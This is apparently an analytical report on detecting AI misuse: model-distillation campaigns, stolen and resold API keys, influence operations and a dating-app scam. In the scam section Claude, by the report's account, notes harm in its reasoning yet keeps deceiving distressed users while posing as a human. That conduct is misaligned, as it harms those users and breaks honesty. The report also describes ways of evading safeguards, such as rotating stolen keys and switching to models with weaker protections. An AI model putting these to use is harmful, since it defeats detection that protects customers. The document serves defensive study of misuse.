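These checks should make replacement accounts more expensive, because a reseller can invent an email address in seconds but has to spend more on a convincing identity. Location alone is a weak trigger, since most of the 5,380 accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. By February, Anthropic had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators exploited these routes most often.

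Anthropic has trained some classifiers specifically to detect requests that try to extract a model's abilities. If it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. Classifiers can respond much faster than an investigation, but they have little to detect when the requests come from ordinary users, as Moonshot's forwarded requests did.

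Product changes reduce the value of the data that operators still collect. Claude now summarises its reasoning, so a copied conversation is less useful for training another model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model also gives new API accounts less freedom to alter earlier parts of a conversation. An operator with older accounts might avoid this safeguard, and resellers often use keys stolen from established customers.

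A safeguard may also just move the copying to another model. Zhipu, a Chinese company that uses the name Z.ai abroad, tried to copy the computer security skills of Anthropic's Fable model. It gave up when Fable's safeguards made the results worse, then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Someone who looked only at Fable's records would think the safeguards had succeeded. Unless Anthropic told it, the other American company would see new accounts without knowing what their operators had already tried.

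### Reports from Google, OpenAI and US agencies

Other American companies have described similar campaigns in less detail. According to the news site TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade detection and third-party services to hide where requests came from, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. In written testimony to the same committee in April, Mahmood quoted the memo's reference to "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

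Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain the reasoning of its Gemini models. This was smaller than any of the campaigns in Anthropic's February report. Google's problem wasn't necessarily smaller, because the companies may have counted different things, and a company that links fewer accounts will report smaller campaigns.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy AI models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubted that the White House's plan would deter Chinese AI companies.

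On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a more detailed document, the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

The agencies recommend monitoring several infrastructure signals. One is the ratio of use to subscriptions. If eight developers share a subscription meant for one person and work in shifts, the account may run near its limit day and night. Another is a new account that reaches maximum use immediately, since most people start slowly. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists others from the advisory, including similar registration and payment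 details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic.

Operators can weaken some of these signals. The advisory describes intermediaries that automatically disguise details about the user, and companies that switch to another route when a provider blocks them. A campaign spread over four AI companies may also look small to each of them. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud providers and intermediaries to compare the signals they observe, which would extend signal sharing from two teams in one company to a whole industry. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have.

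The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers without telling them. This avoids alerting the operator, but it is risky when the signal is uncertain. A business that sends a million legitimate requests on one topic might receive worse answers for months without knowing it had anything to appeal, whereas a banned customer would at least know that something had happened.

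The agencies' conclusions only partly confirm Anthropic's. They name five of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report and add StepFun, but leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime. SecureWorld notes that the advisory cites company disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of accounts. The advisory also repeats the report that MiniMax shifted to a new model within 24 hours. If the agencies took these points from Anthropic, the advisory does not independently confirm them.

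At least one passage in the advisory has inconsistent dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek may have copied these two later, but not in the period stated. The agencies also suggest that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. As SecureWorld notes, this is an inference, and the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction.

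### The replies from China

The companies have mostly not answered the specific charges in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed reported on the February disclosure. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a company that appeared in Anthropic's next report.

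Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios's written accusation that the company drew on Anthropic's Fable in developing its Kimi K3 model. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Xia as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that completing the research, copying, training and release in 15 days would be a world record.

The argument is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic had announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, about five weeks before Xia's date for K3. Five weeks is still very little time to build a leading model from scratch, but it could be enough to use another model's answers in the last stage of training.

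However, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The September advisory repeats that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5, but Anthropic's report from the same month says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, a different Claude model. The only attempt on Fable described in Anthropic's report is the one Zhipu abandoned.

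On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in November, describes talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, Chinese officials there also called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

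The officials are right about training on another model's answers, which Anthropic and the US agencies agree is legitimate in general. But this doesn't answer the allegation that the companies got access through false identities and stolen cards.

The comparison with American companies has a similar weakness. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on open Chinese models. The makers of those models published them for others to use, so the American developers didn't need a network of fake accounts.

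Critics outside China have also questioned the American position. According to TechInformed, Erik Cambria, an AI professor in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry. Johnson, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop, noted that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own use of copyrighted work for training.

Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Lawyers cited by TechInformed doubt that an AI company holds copyright in what its model writes. The companies therefore rely largely on their contracts, which are of little use against a customer with a false name. This makes it more important to link accounts and identify who runs them than it would be if the copied text were clear proof of a violation.

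### How far the companies' evidence can be trusted

Anthropic has both a commercial and a political interest in these reports. The companies it accuses sell competing models, and in February it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. According to TechInformed, Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic might have disclosed the campaigns partly to build this case.

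Some evidence comes from outside the American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that training on American models' answers had become common in Chinese industry. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and using them to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material.

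These documents make it more plausible that Chinese companies wanted Claude's answers, but they are not evidence of fraudulent account networks. They also point to a gap in the methods used to detect copying. One account sending 500 requests a day could collect 5,000 answers in ten days, and a search for coordinated networks would miss it because there would be no other accounts to link it to.

Sources also disagree about how much such copying has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counting exchanges can't settle the dispute, because a small set of well-chosen answers may improve a model more than millions of routine ones.

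AI companies describe only the campaigns they caught, and nobody knows how many they missed. Recall is therefore unknown, which is the most serious gap in the evidence for judging detection. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the accounts it linked or banned belonged to honest customers, so readers can't calculate precision. The increase from 16 million exchanges in one report to 151 million for a single company in the next could reflect more copying, better linkage of accounts, or both.

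Even so, the cases are reasonable evidence for combining signals. Shared payments, timing and metadata connected accounts whose individual requests looked ordinary, and the prompts helped distinguish copying from other uses of the same networks. But Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of what it would have found with only one kind of signal, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The reports are much less informative about merging teams. Anthropic doesn't say whether the payment links, addresses and metadata came from its security team or from the account abuse engineers in Safeguards, its trust and safety department.

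## Reports of stolen keys and resold access

Some resellers use API keys stolen from paying customers instead of opening accounts under false names. The theft is a security failure and the thief's requests to the model may be misuse, so the security and abuse teams both have reason to investigate from the start. Checking the account's provenance helps little, because the account is genuine and its owner may have passed every identity check and paid every bill for years.

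### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In July 2024, Phillip Misner, the head of Microsoft's AI incident response team, learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The key gave access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses paid access to OpenAI's models. Misner's team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The team escalated the problem into a company-wide security response, as Microsoft recounted in May 2025.

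Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, reports that Microsoft first found someone using customers' keys to generate prohibited content and then learned through its investigation that the keys were stolen.

Microsoft calls the group behind the images Storm-2139 and divides it into three parts. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and sold access, and users made the images. When a user typed a prompt, the software sent it through an intermediary server to Azure with a stolen key attached. The request then appeared to come from the customer who owned the key.

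It isn't fully clear where the keys came from. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had collected customers' credentials from public websites. In its complaint, Microsoft alleged systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but said it did not know how the group got all the keys.

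Of the seven users the complaint lists as defendants, four allegedly made abusive images. The other three gained unlawful access but didn't appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. A reviewer reading those three users' prompts would have had no reason to act, since the only sign of misuse was the stolen credentials. Microsoft chose whom to sue, so the four-to-three ratio may not hold for the group's other users.

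From Microsoft's account, its teams seem to have investigated together. The incident response team found the first key, and the Digital Crimes Unit, which brings legal cases against cybercriminals, took the group to court. A data analyst in that unit studied the prompts and images and concluded that the users had clearly meant to get around the filters. Microsoft attaches hidden data to generated images, which helped investigators trace many of them to its service, although the group's software could remove this data. Microsoft doesn't say whether these teams had the same boss.

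Microsoft sued ten unidentified people under American computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws on 19 December 2024, about five months after the discovery. The court let it seize a website that the group relied on. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*, Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own investigators and obtained a faster way to get evidence from other companies.

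The court unsealed the case in January 2025, and members of the group began to guess who the defendants were and blame one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to accuse fellow members. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

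Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, says that the seizure cut off the group's income. It mentions no judgment, damages or arrests in this case, though it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other operations. Microsoft called the lawsuit a powerful deterrent because of how the group's members reacted. Their messages strongly suggest that the lawsuit alarmed them, but are weak evidence that it discouraged anyone else.

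### What a stolen key is worth

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three benefits of a stolen key to the thief, who can sell it ("loot"), run work on it at the owner's expense ("compute"), and hide behind the owner's name ("cover").

Thieves often sell keys to brokers, who supply resellers. A reseller uses each key until it stops working or reaches its spending limit, then replaces it. Resellers can also serve companies that want a model's answers for illicit distillation. According to Anthropic, most of the stolen access comes from legitimate customers who accidentally exposed their keys in public code, websites or mobile apps.

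Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) warns of underground markets for stolen credentials and of victims with bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Google figures cited in David's *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some had lost $1 million by the time the access was cut off. Google believes that a service called Jet Night, which sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, ran on stolen keys.

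At that price, Jet Night would need nearly 1,700 subscribers to take in $100,000 a month, and some victims lost more than that in a day. A reseller with stolen keys can let its customers use as much as they like because the victims are billed for it. If it paid for its own access, it would lose money on heavy users.

Stolen keys also make attacks cheaper by giving attackers free computing. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

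The third benefit, cover, matters most for detection. The AI company's records attribute everything done with a key to its owner. The contract may also hold the owner responsible, as Microsoft's customer agreement does for any use that breaks the agreement. So when the company finds misuse, it first suspects the key's owner, who is the victim of the theft.

### Attacks run on other people's keys

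Anthropic's report describes several groups that benefited from this cover. One, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, consisted of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks. They used this key to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity company and continue an attack on a nonprofit organisation they had already breached.

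One affiliate also kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards. Many requests for help with an online shop look like ordinary programming, so a classifier that looks for attacks might not flag them. But if the requests came from the same unfamiliar network as the attacks, an analyst could attribute both to the thief.

In another case, GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks for a month in spring 2026, using only stolen keys. The hacktivist breached at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their target list. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

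The hacktivist's software switched between stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Many of the links between accounts that exposed the distillation campaigns are missing here, because the stolen keys belong to real, unrelated businesses with their own payment cards and account histories. The thief connects these accounts and may leave traces in the network addresses, timing or text of the requests.

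GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously targeted hotel booking and financial technology companies, began targeting the AI industry. The criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys for several AI providers, then used the keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. In a later campaign, the same infrastructure was used to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

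The attack on the vendor used the vendor's own keys, so the vendor was paying for it. A reviewer reading the requests could have thought a company was testing its own security, which is usually legitimate. A change in where the requests came from would have been a reason to doubt that explanation.

The fourth case, GTG-50021, was a fake reseller. Its Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking operators offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Their software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the operators sold to other resellers. If Anthropic later found misuse on one of those accounts, the owner would have tried to buy from an unauthorised service but would not have committed the misuse.

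Anthropic says that the keys used in the break-ins by the ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-50020 were stolen from customers' systems, and that the thieves never compromised its own. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because customers often expose their keys by accident. Anthropic doesn't report how it discovered the thefts, or whether any owner noticed first. The periods of three weeks and a month suggest that such cover can work for a long time, although investigators may have been watching for part of it.

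### One stolen key from both sides

In an invented example, a small firm sells bookkeeping software that uses an AI model to read invoices. The firm normally uses its API key to send about 2,000 requests each weekday, from the same two servers, and almost none at weekends. One Friday, a developer accidentally publishes the key. On Saturday, a thief begins using it to plan a break-in at a retailer.

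| Period | What the content shows | What the key's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Before Saturday | Invoices and receipts | About 2,000 requests each weekday, from two servers |
| Saturday and Sunday | Requests for help breaking into a retailer's network | 300 requests an hour, from a network the firm has never used |
| From Monday | Invoices, mixed with requests about the retailer | The usual 2,000 requests a day from the two servers, plus 300 an hour from the new network |

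A trust and safety reviewer who saw only the content might conclude that a bookkeeping firm had started hacking, and ban it. A security analyst who saw only the records would have reason to suspect theft, but the firm might instead have launched a new product or hired a second hosting company.

To settle the question, someone has to match each request to its source. If every invoice comes from the two servers and every request about the retailer comes from the new network, two different people are almost certainly using the key. If both kinds of request come from the firm's own servers, an employee may be responsible, or a thief may have broken into the servers. Knowing that the account has suspicious content and unusual traffic isn't enough, because either could occur in all three situations.

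The right response to the theft is to revoke the key and warn its owner. Banning the firm's account would also stop the thief from using the key, but it would shut down the firm's product, and the firm might spend weeks appealing. The thief could switch to another stolen key within minutes.

Revoking a key also disrupts the firm's work, because its software can't read invoices until the firm installs a new one. If the misuse were mild, the AI company could block only the new network and give the firm a few hours to replace the key. Waiting would be harder to justify while an attack on a retailer was under way. Microsoft revoked the stolen access when it discovered the scheme and helped the affected customers improve their security.

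The warning needs to give the firm enough detail to find the leak. If the developer puts the new key in the same public file, someone will steal that one too. Anthropic describes malicious software that stays on a victim's computer and sends the thief each new login, so replacing credentials doesn't help until the victim removes the software. Some ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys inside their victims' accounts, so the firm should check for keys that nobody there recognises.

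The AI company should also keep the firm's payment card and servers off its list of banned infrastructure, so that it doesn't flag innocent customers later. It should list the thief's network instead. Searching other customers' records for that network could reveal more stolen keys whose owners haven't noticed the theft.

A more careful thief would be harder to catch. A thief with 20 keys from similar firms could send 60 requests a day through each, for a total of 1,200, and add only 3% to each firm's traffic, which could easily be normal variation. The rate pattern is then weak evidence, and the new source matters more.

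The network a request comes from doesn't always reveal whether a key has been stolen. When a firm puts a key inside a mobile app, requests may arrive directly from thousands of customers' phones, so the key has no usual network. Such keys are also easy to steal. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials. The best evidence that such a key was stolen may be a change in what it is used for, such as requests about a retailer's network made with an invoice app's key.

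Safety identifiers may not help, because a thief who writes the requests can omit or invent them. If OpenAI then blocked the whole organisation for missing identifiers, it would block the customer whose key was stolen.

A guilty customer could also claim that someone stole the key, as attackers posed as victims in Meta's account appeals. The claim is less convincing if the requests about the retailer came from the firm's office during working hours, though an infected office computer could produce the same records.

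### Who can see the evidence

In this example, one AI company holds both the content and the key's records. Many customers instead reach a model through a cloud platform or another company's app, which divides the evidence between companies.

Azure OpenAI Service, for example, runs on Microsoft's cloud platform. OpenAI made the models, but Microsoft issues the keys, bills the customers and monitors the traffic. According to the complaint, classifiers scan prompts and answers, while other software checks for patterns such as how often a customer's prompts contain harmful content. Authorised Microsoft staff may read flagged content after a manager approves their access.

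When staff confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend customers who do neither, or whose abuse is severe or repeated. Contacting the customer first works well for stolen keys, because the owner learns of the problem before losing the service. But the example pattern in the complaint depends on harmful content, so the three users who broke in without making prohibited images might never have matched it.

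Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, so if it discovered a theft 40 days after the theft began, the first ten days of content would be gone. Microsoft also separates the stored content by customer, and reviewers can open only what the system has flagged. These limits protect customers' privacy, but they probably make it harder to compare what one thief asked through several customers' keys.

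Some customers with sensitive data can get approval to switch off abuse monitoring, and Microsoft then stores none of their prompts or answers. For these customers, an investigator would have to rely mainly on infrastructure signals. A sudden change in where requests come from could still suggest theft, but Microsoft could not read the thief's prompts afterwards.

When a customer reaches the model through an app or AI vendor, the AI company sees the vendor's key, while the vendor knows which of its users sent each request. If a thief copies the vendor's key and uses it elsewhere, the requests will probably come from a new source, which the AI company can detect. If a thief logs in to the vendor's app with a stolen password, the requests still come from the vendor's server, and only the vendor can see the unusual login.

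GTG-50020 took keys for several AI providers from one vendor. Each provider could see how its own key was used, but only the vendor knew all the keys at risk. A provider that noticed the theft could warn the vendor, which could then replace the other keys. If the provider banned the vendor without warning it, the thief could keep using the other providers' models.

An unauthorised reseller has even less reason to cooperate. Storm-2139's server logged prompts and saved the images to a rented Amazon computer in Virginia, so some of the best evidence about its users was outside Microsoft's systems. Microsoft went to court to seize the website and get evidence from the companies that hosted the group's infrastructure. Microsoft would still have seen only part of the operation because, according to the complaint, some defendants had versions of the software for Google's and other companies' AI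 services.

Anthropic could see less of what happened to the fake Claude reseller's customers, because their requests went to another model. It had no prompts to read and no unusual traffic to notice until someone used the stolen credentials. A customer could have noticed earlier that the answers weren't coming from Claude, but reporting it would have meant admitting to buying from an unauthorised reseller.

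## Reports on influence operations, scams and biological research

A thief who uses a stolen key to break into a retailer asks the model for help with a break-in, but other operators ask for a social media comment, a flirtatious reply or a paragraph of a grant application, as many honest users do. Whether such a request is harmful depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer, which a single exchange rarely shows. Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 describe what settled the question in several of these cases.

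### Prompt language and VPNs

An influence operation is an attempt to shape public opinion by people who hide who they are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that wrote short English comments blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Accounts on X posted the comments with links to genuine news stories. Many Americans sincerely hold this view, and OpenAI calls the debate legitimate, so a reviewer who read only one comment would have had no reason to object.

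The content was a problem because of who had written it. The users gave their instructions in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China.

Neither writing in Simplified Chinese nor using a VPN is strong evidence of an influence operation alone. A student in Shanghai who uses ChatGPT for homework would do both. Such customers probably far outnumber influence operators, so a rule that flagged everyone who did both would mostly be wrong. The request to pose as an American narrows the group considerably, though a novelist might ask for the same thing.

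These signals are more useful when they contradict what a user claims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm, inviting US state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. The emails resembled ordinary recruitment, but the users wrote in Simplified characters, while people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. A real Hong Kong firm could employ mainland staff, however. The users were also mostly active during mainland business hours, which adds little because Hong Kong is in the same time zone. OpenAI concluded only that the users might have been trying to recruit the officials as intelligence sources, and it found no evidence that anyone had replied.

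Prompt language is a content signal, but investigators use it here as evidence of account provenance.

### Work reports shown to the model

The people behind the data-centre comments also had ChatGPT polish reports on their social media operations. The reports explained how to build believable Facebook accounts, keep backups and prevent the platform from detecting coordination. From this material, OpenAI judged that they probably worked on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

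Paperwork was even more important as evidence in a case from the February report. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which revealed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

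A filter that checked each request separately would have found one forbidden request, which the model had already refused, and one editing job. The account's history showed that the two were connected, much as the record of suspicious requests did in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

Other status reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. The user mentioned 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts, and tactics such as false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. The related posts that investigators found online did not appear to come from ChatGPT, so a classifier checking the model's answers for propaganda would not have detected them.

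Someone who writes reports for superiors has reason to exaggerate, so OpenAI looked for public traces of the campaign. One report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which investigators found on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, often on accounts created around that time. Finding such a rare phrase from a private report in public posts is strong evidence that the campaign existed.

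The evidence of the programme's size is much weaker. Investigators found only a handful of uses of the hashtag, and the campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit views. According to the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all the user's claims, since some of the evidence is available only to social media companies and some of the activity took place offline.

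This kind of detection depends on careless operators. A team that writes its reports on its own computers and asks ChatGPT only for comments gives investigators much less evidence. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often an account's content reveals its purpose.

### The same text on other sites

An AI company can also search the public internet for text that its model wrote. The February report describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. None of these X accounts had a declared connection to Rybar.

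Exact matches connect accounts much like the repeated wording that Ichikawa and colleagues studied on X. Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI can also check which customer requested the words and when, but it couldn't determine how the text reached the X accounts, some of which also posted material from elsewhere. The account owners may have been employees, paid promoters or sympathisers.

The matches also showed that a reviewer who saw only the prompt could not have known which tweet would reach a large audience. One of the six tweets got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827.

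Text can also link people who share no infrastructure. Another group of users wrote comments defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The users appeared to be in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere, so a search for common network addresses might have missed the connection. But one Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate instructions that seemed to be for a colleague in Pakistan, and the Pakistani user asked for help following a set of instructions on how to run the operation.

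The evidence is weaker for part of a campaign in the June report. OpenAI banned accounts that wrote comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy, and tied them to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of the posts about stolen data appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so it relied on behaviour to link the two groups, such as accounts from both quoting the same tweet within hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appeared to have suspended them independently.

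This makes a common operator plausible, but it's weaker evidence than matching text. OpenAI was also the target of the false claims, and it needs the data centres that the other campaign criticised, so it had an interest in both disputes.

### Judging a website that the model didn't write

The August case relied most on someone reading and judging content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The users wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. That instruction is more suspicious than writing in Russian, though a Russian emigrant who wanted natural English might ask for something similar.

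Most of the posts advertised the institute's articles, as a university press office would. To judge whether the posts were deceptive, investigators had to examine the institute's website, which ChatGPT hadn't written. They checked 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that 34 were copies from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of a food scientist. Another page called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition"; "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

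To discover this, someone had to read the articles, search for the originals and recognise a Slavic word in an English text about Germany, because a login record couldn't have shown any of it.

The magazine Fortune provided some independent confirmation. In *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor the institute listed as an expert, denied any association with it. Another listed author hadn't known the site was using her name, and some listed experts had died before the institute existed.

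The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank and argued that other people citing its work or using its name doesn't prove cooperation or a common purpose. That is a fair point about the ChatGPT accounts, which show that people in Russia promoted the institute but not that they ran it. OpenAI said it couldn't determine how those users were related to the institute or to a few real people in Israel who may have represented it. The copied articles are still good evidence that the website misled its readers, regardless of who ran it.

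### When accounts share no infrastructure

Anthropic's September report covers nine more influence operations. Some hid in their text what could be seen in their infrastructure, and others did the reverse.

| Operation | How it was disguised | Evidence of who or what was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Each site posed as an independent newsroom | Shared hosting, and nearly identical articles published within three minutes |
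| Three accounts working for Iranian state institutions | VPNs and foreign phone numbers | Users named their locations, employers and roles in conversation |
| A network aligned with the MEK, an Iranian opposition group | No shared account infrastructure | A shared AI agent platform, with the same playbook in every workspace |
| Fake news supporting a Bangladeshi party | One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts | A program that requested fixed batches of headlines, stories and image prompts |

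Flagging only accounts that show both suspicious content and shared infrastructure keeps false alarms low, but it would have missed the MEK network, whose accounts had no infrastructure in common. A company could automatically ban accounts that show both signs and send cases with strong evidence of only one to an investigator.

### A dating service staffed by software

Anthropic's largest scam case, GTG-15001, involved a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of at most about 94 per person.

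The studio's prompt told Claude to play a character, never admit to being automated, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and take the conversation through set stages. A companion app might also tell a model to stay in character, but its customers know they are talking to software. The prompt didn't include the dating apps' advertising, which determined whether their customers knew this. The conversations also didn't show that each message counted against a quota that customers had to pay to refill.

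In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. In some of these, a customer had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the answers might have flagged these conversations, but they were rare.

The studio also hired roughly one real person for every three AI personas. These people took video calls and followed customers on social media, so a suspicious customer could get apparent proof that the service was genuine. This probably reduced complaints that might have exposed it.

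The studio was easier to detect through its accounts than through its prompts. It got access to Claude through Chinese resellers and rotated among their accounts. Anthropic looks for reseller networks regardless of what their customers are doing, so it could ban these accounts without knowing about the dating apps. Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts this way.

But a ban of this kind can leave the scam undiscovered. Anthropic also banned accounts that the studio's employees held directly, which required identifying the operator. The report doesn't explain which signal first led investigators to the studio, or how many of its accounts Anthropic had already banned as ordinary reseller accounts.

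A Cambodian scam in OpenAI's February report was easier to recognise from its content. The scammers used one API account and a group of ChatGPT accounts to defraud Indonesian men through a fake dating agency. Their chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, which could pass for role-play. But the scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, meaning the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

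An analyst who saw only the receptionist's conversations would have had a much harder case. The staff's reports showed what the conversations were for, but only if someone had connected the API customer with the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made that connection.

### Why the findings went to other companies

Cutting off the Chinese studio's access to Claude couldn't remove its apps from people's phones, so Anthropic told Apple and Google who published the apps and how the studio evaded their app store reviews. One component activated only while a store was reviewing the app. The studio also varied the names in its code to defeat checks for similar apps, and could hide a feature that sent customers to outside payment processors.

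Other AI companies needed to know about the scheme because the studio had divided the work among several models. One company's model suggested replies for the hired staff to choose from, and an image-editing model made profile pictures. Each of these companies saw even less of the scheme than Anthropic did. The studio could also have replaced Claude with another company's model after the ban.

Anthropic also received a tip from OpenAI that someone had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing political tweets about Kenya in batches of exactly 50. The user had promoted shops with the same template, so the requests could have been mistaken for marketing.

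In another case, Meta gave OpenAI a lead about a user who was writing articles on African politics. Some of the articles appeared on Facebook pages, and Meta could see that a few of these pages had administrators in Russia or Ukraine. OpenAI could see that the user sometimes pasted in edits in Russian and attributed them to a manager. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed.

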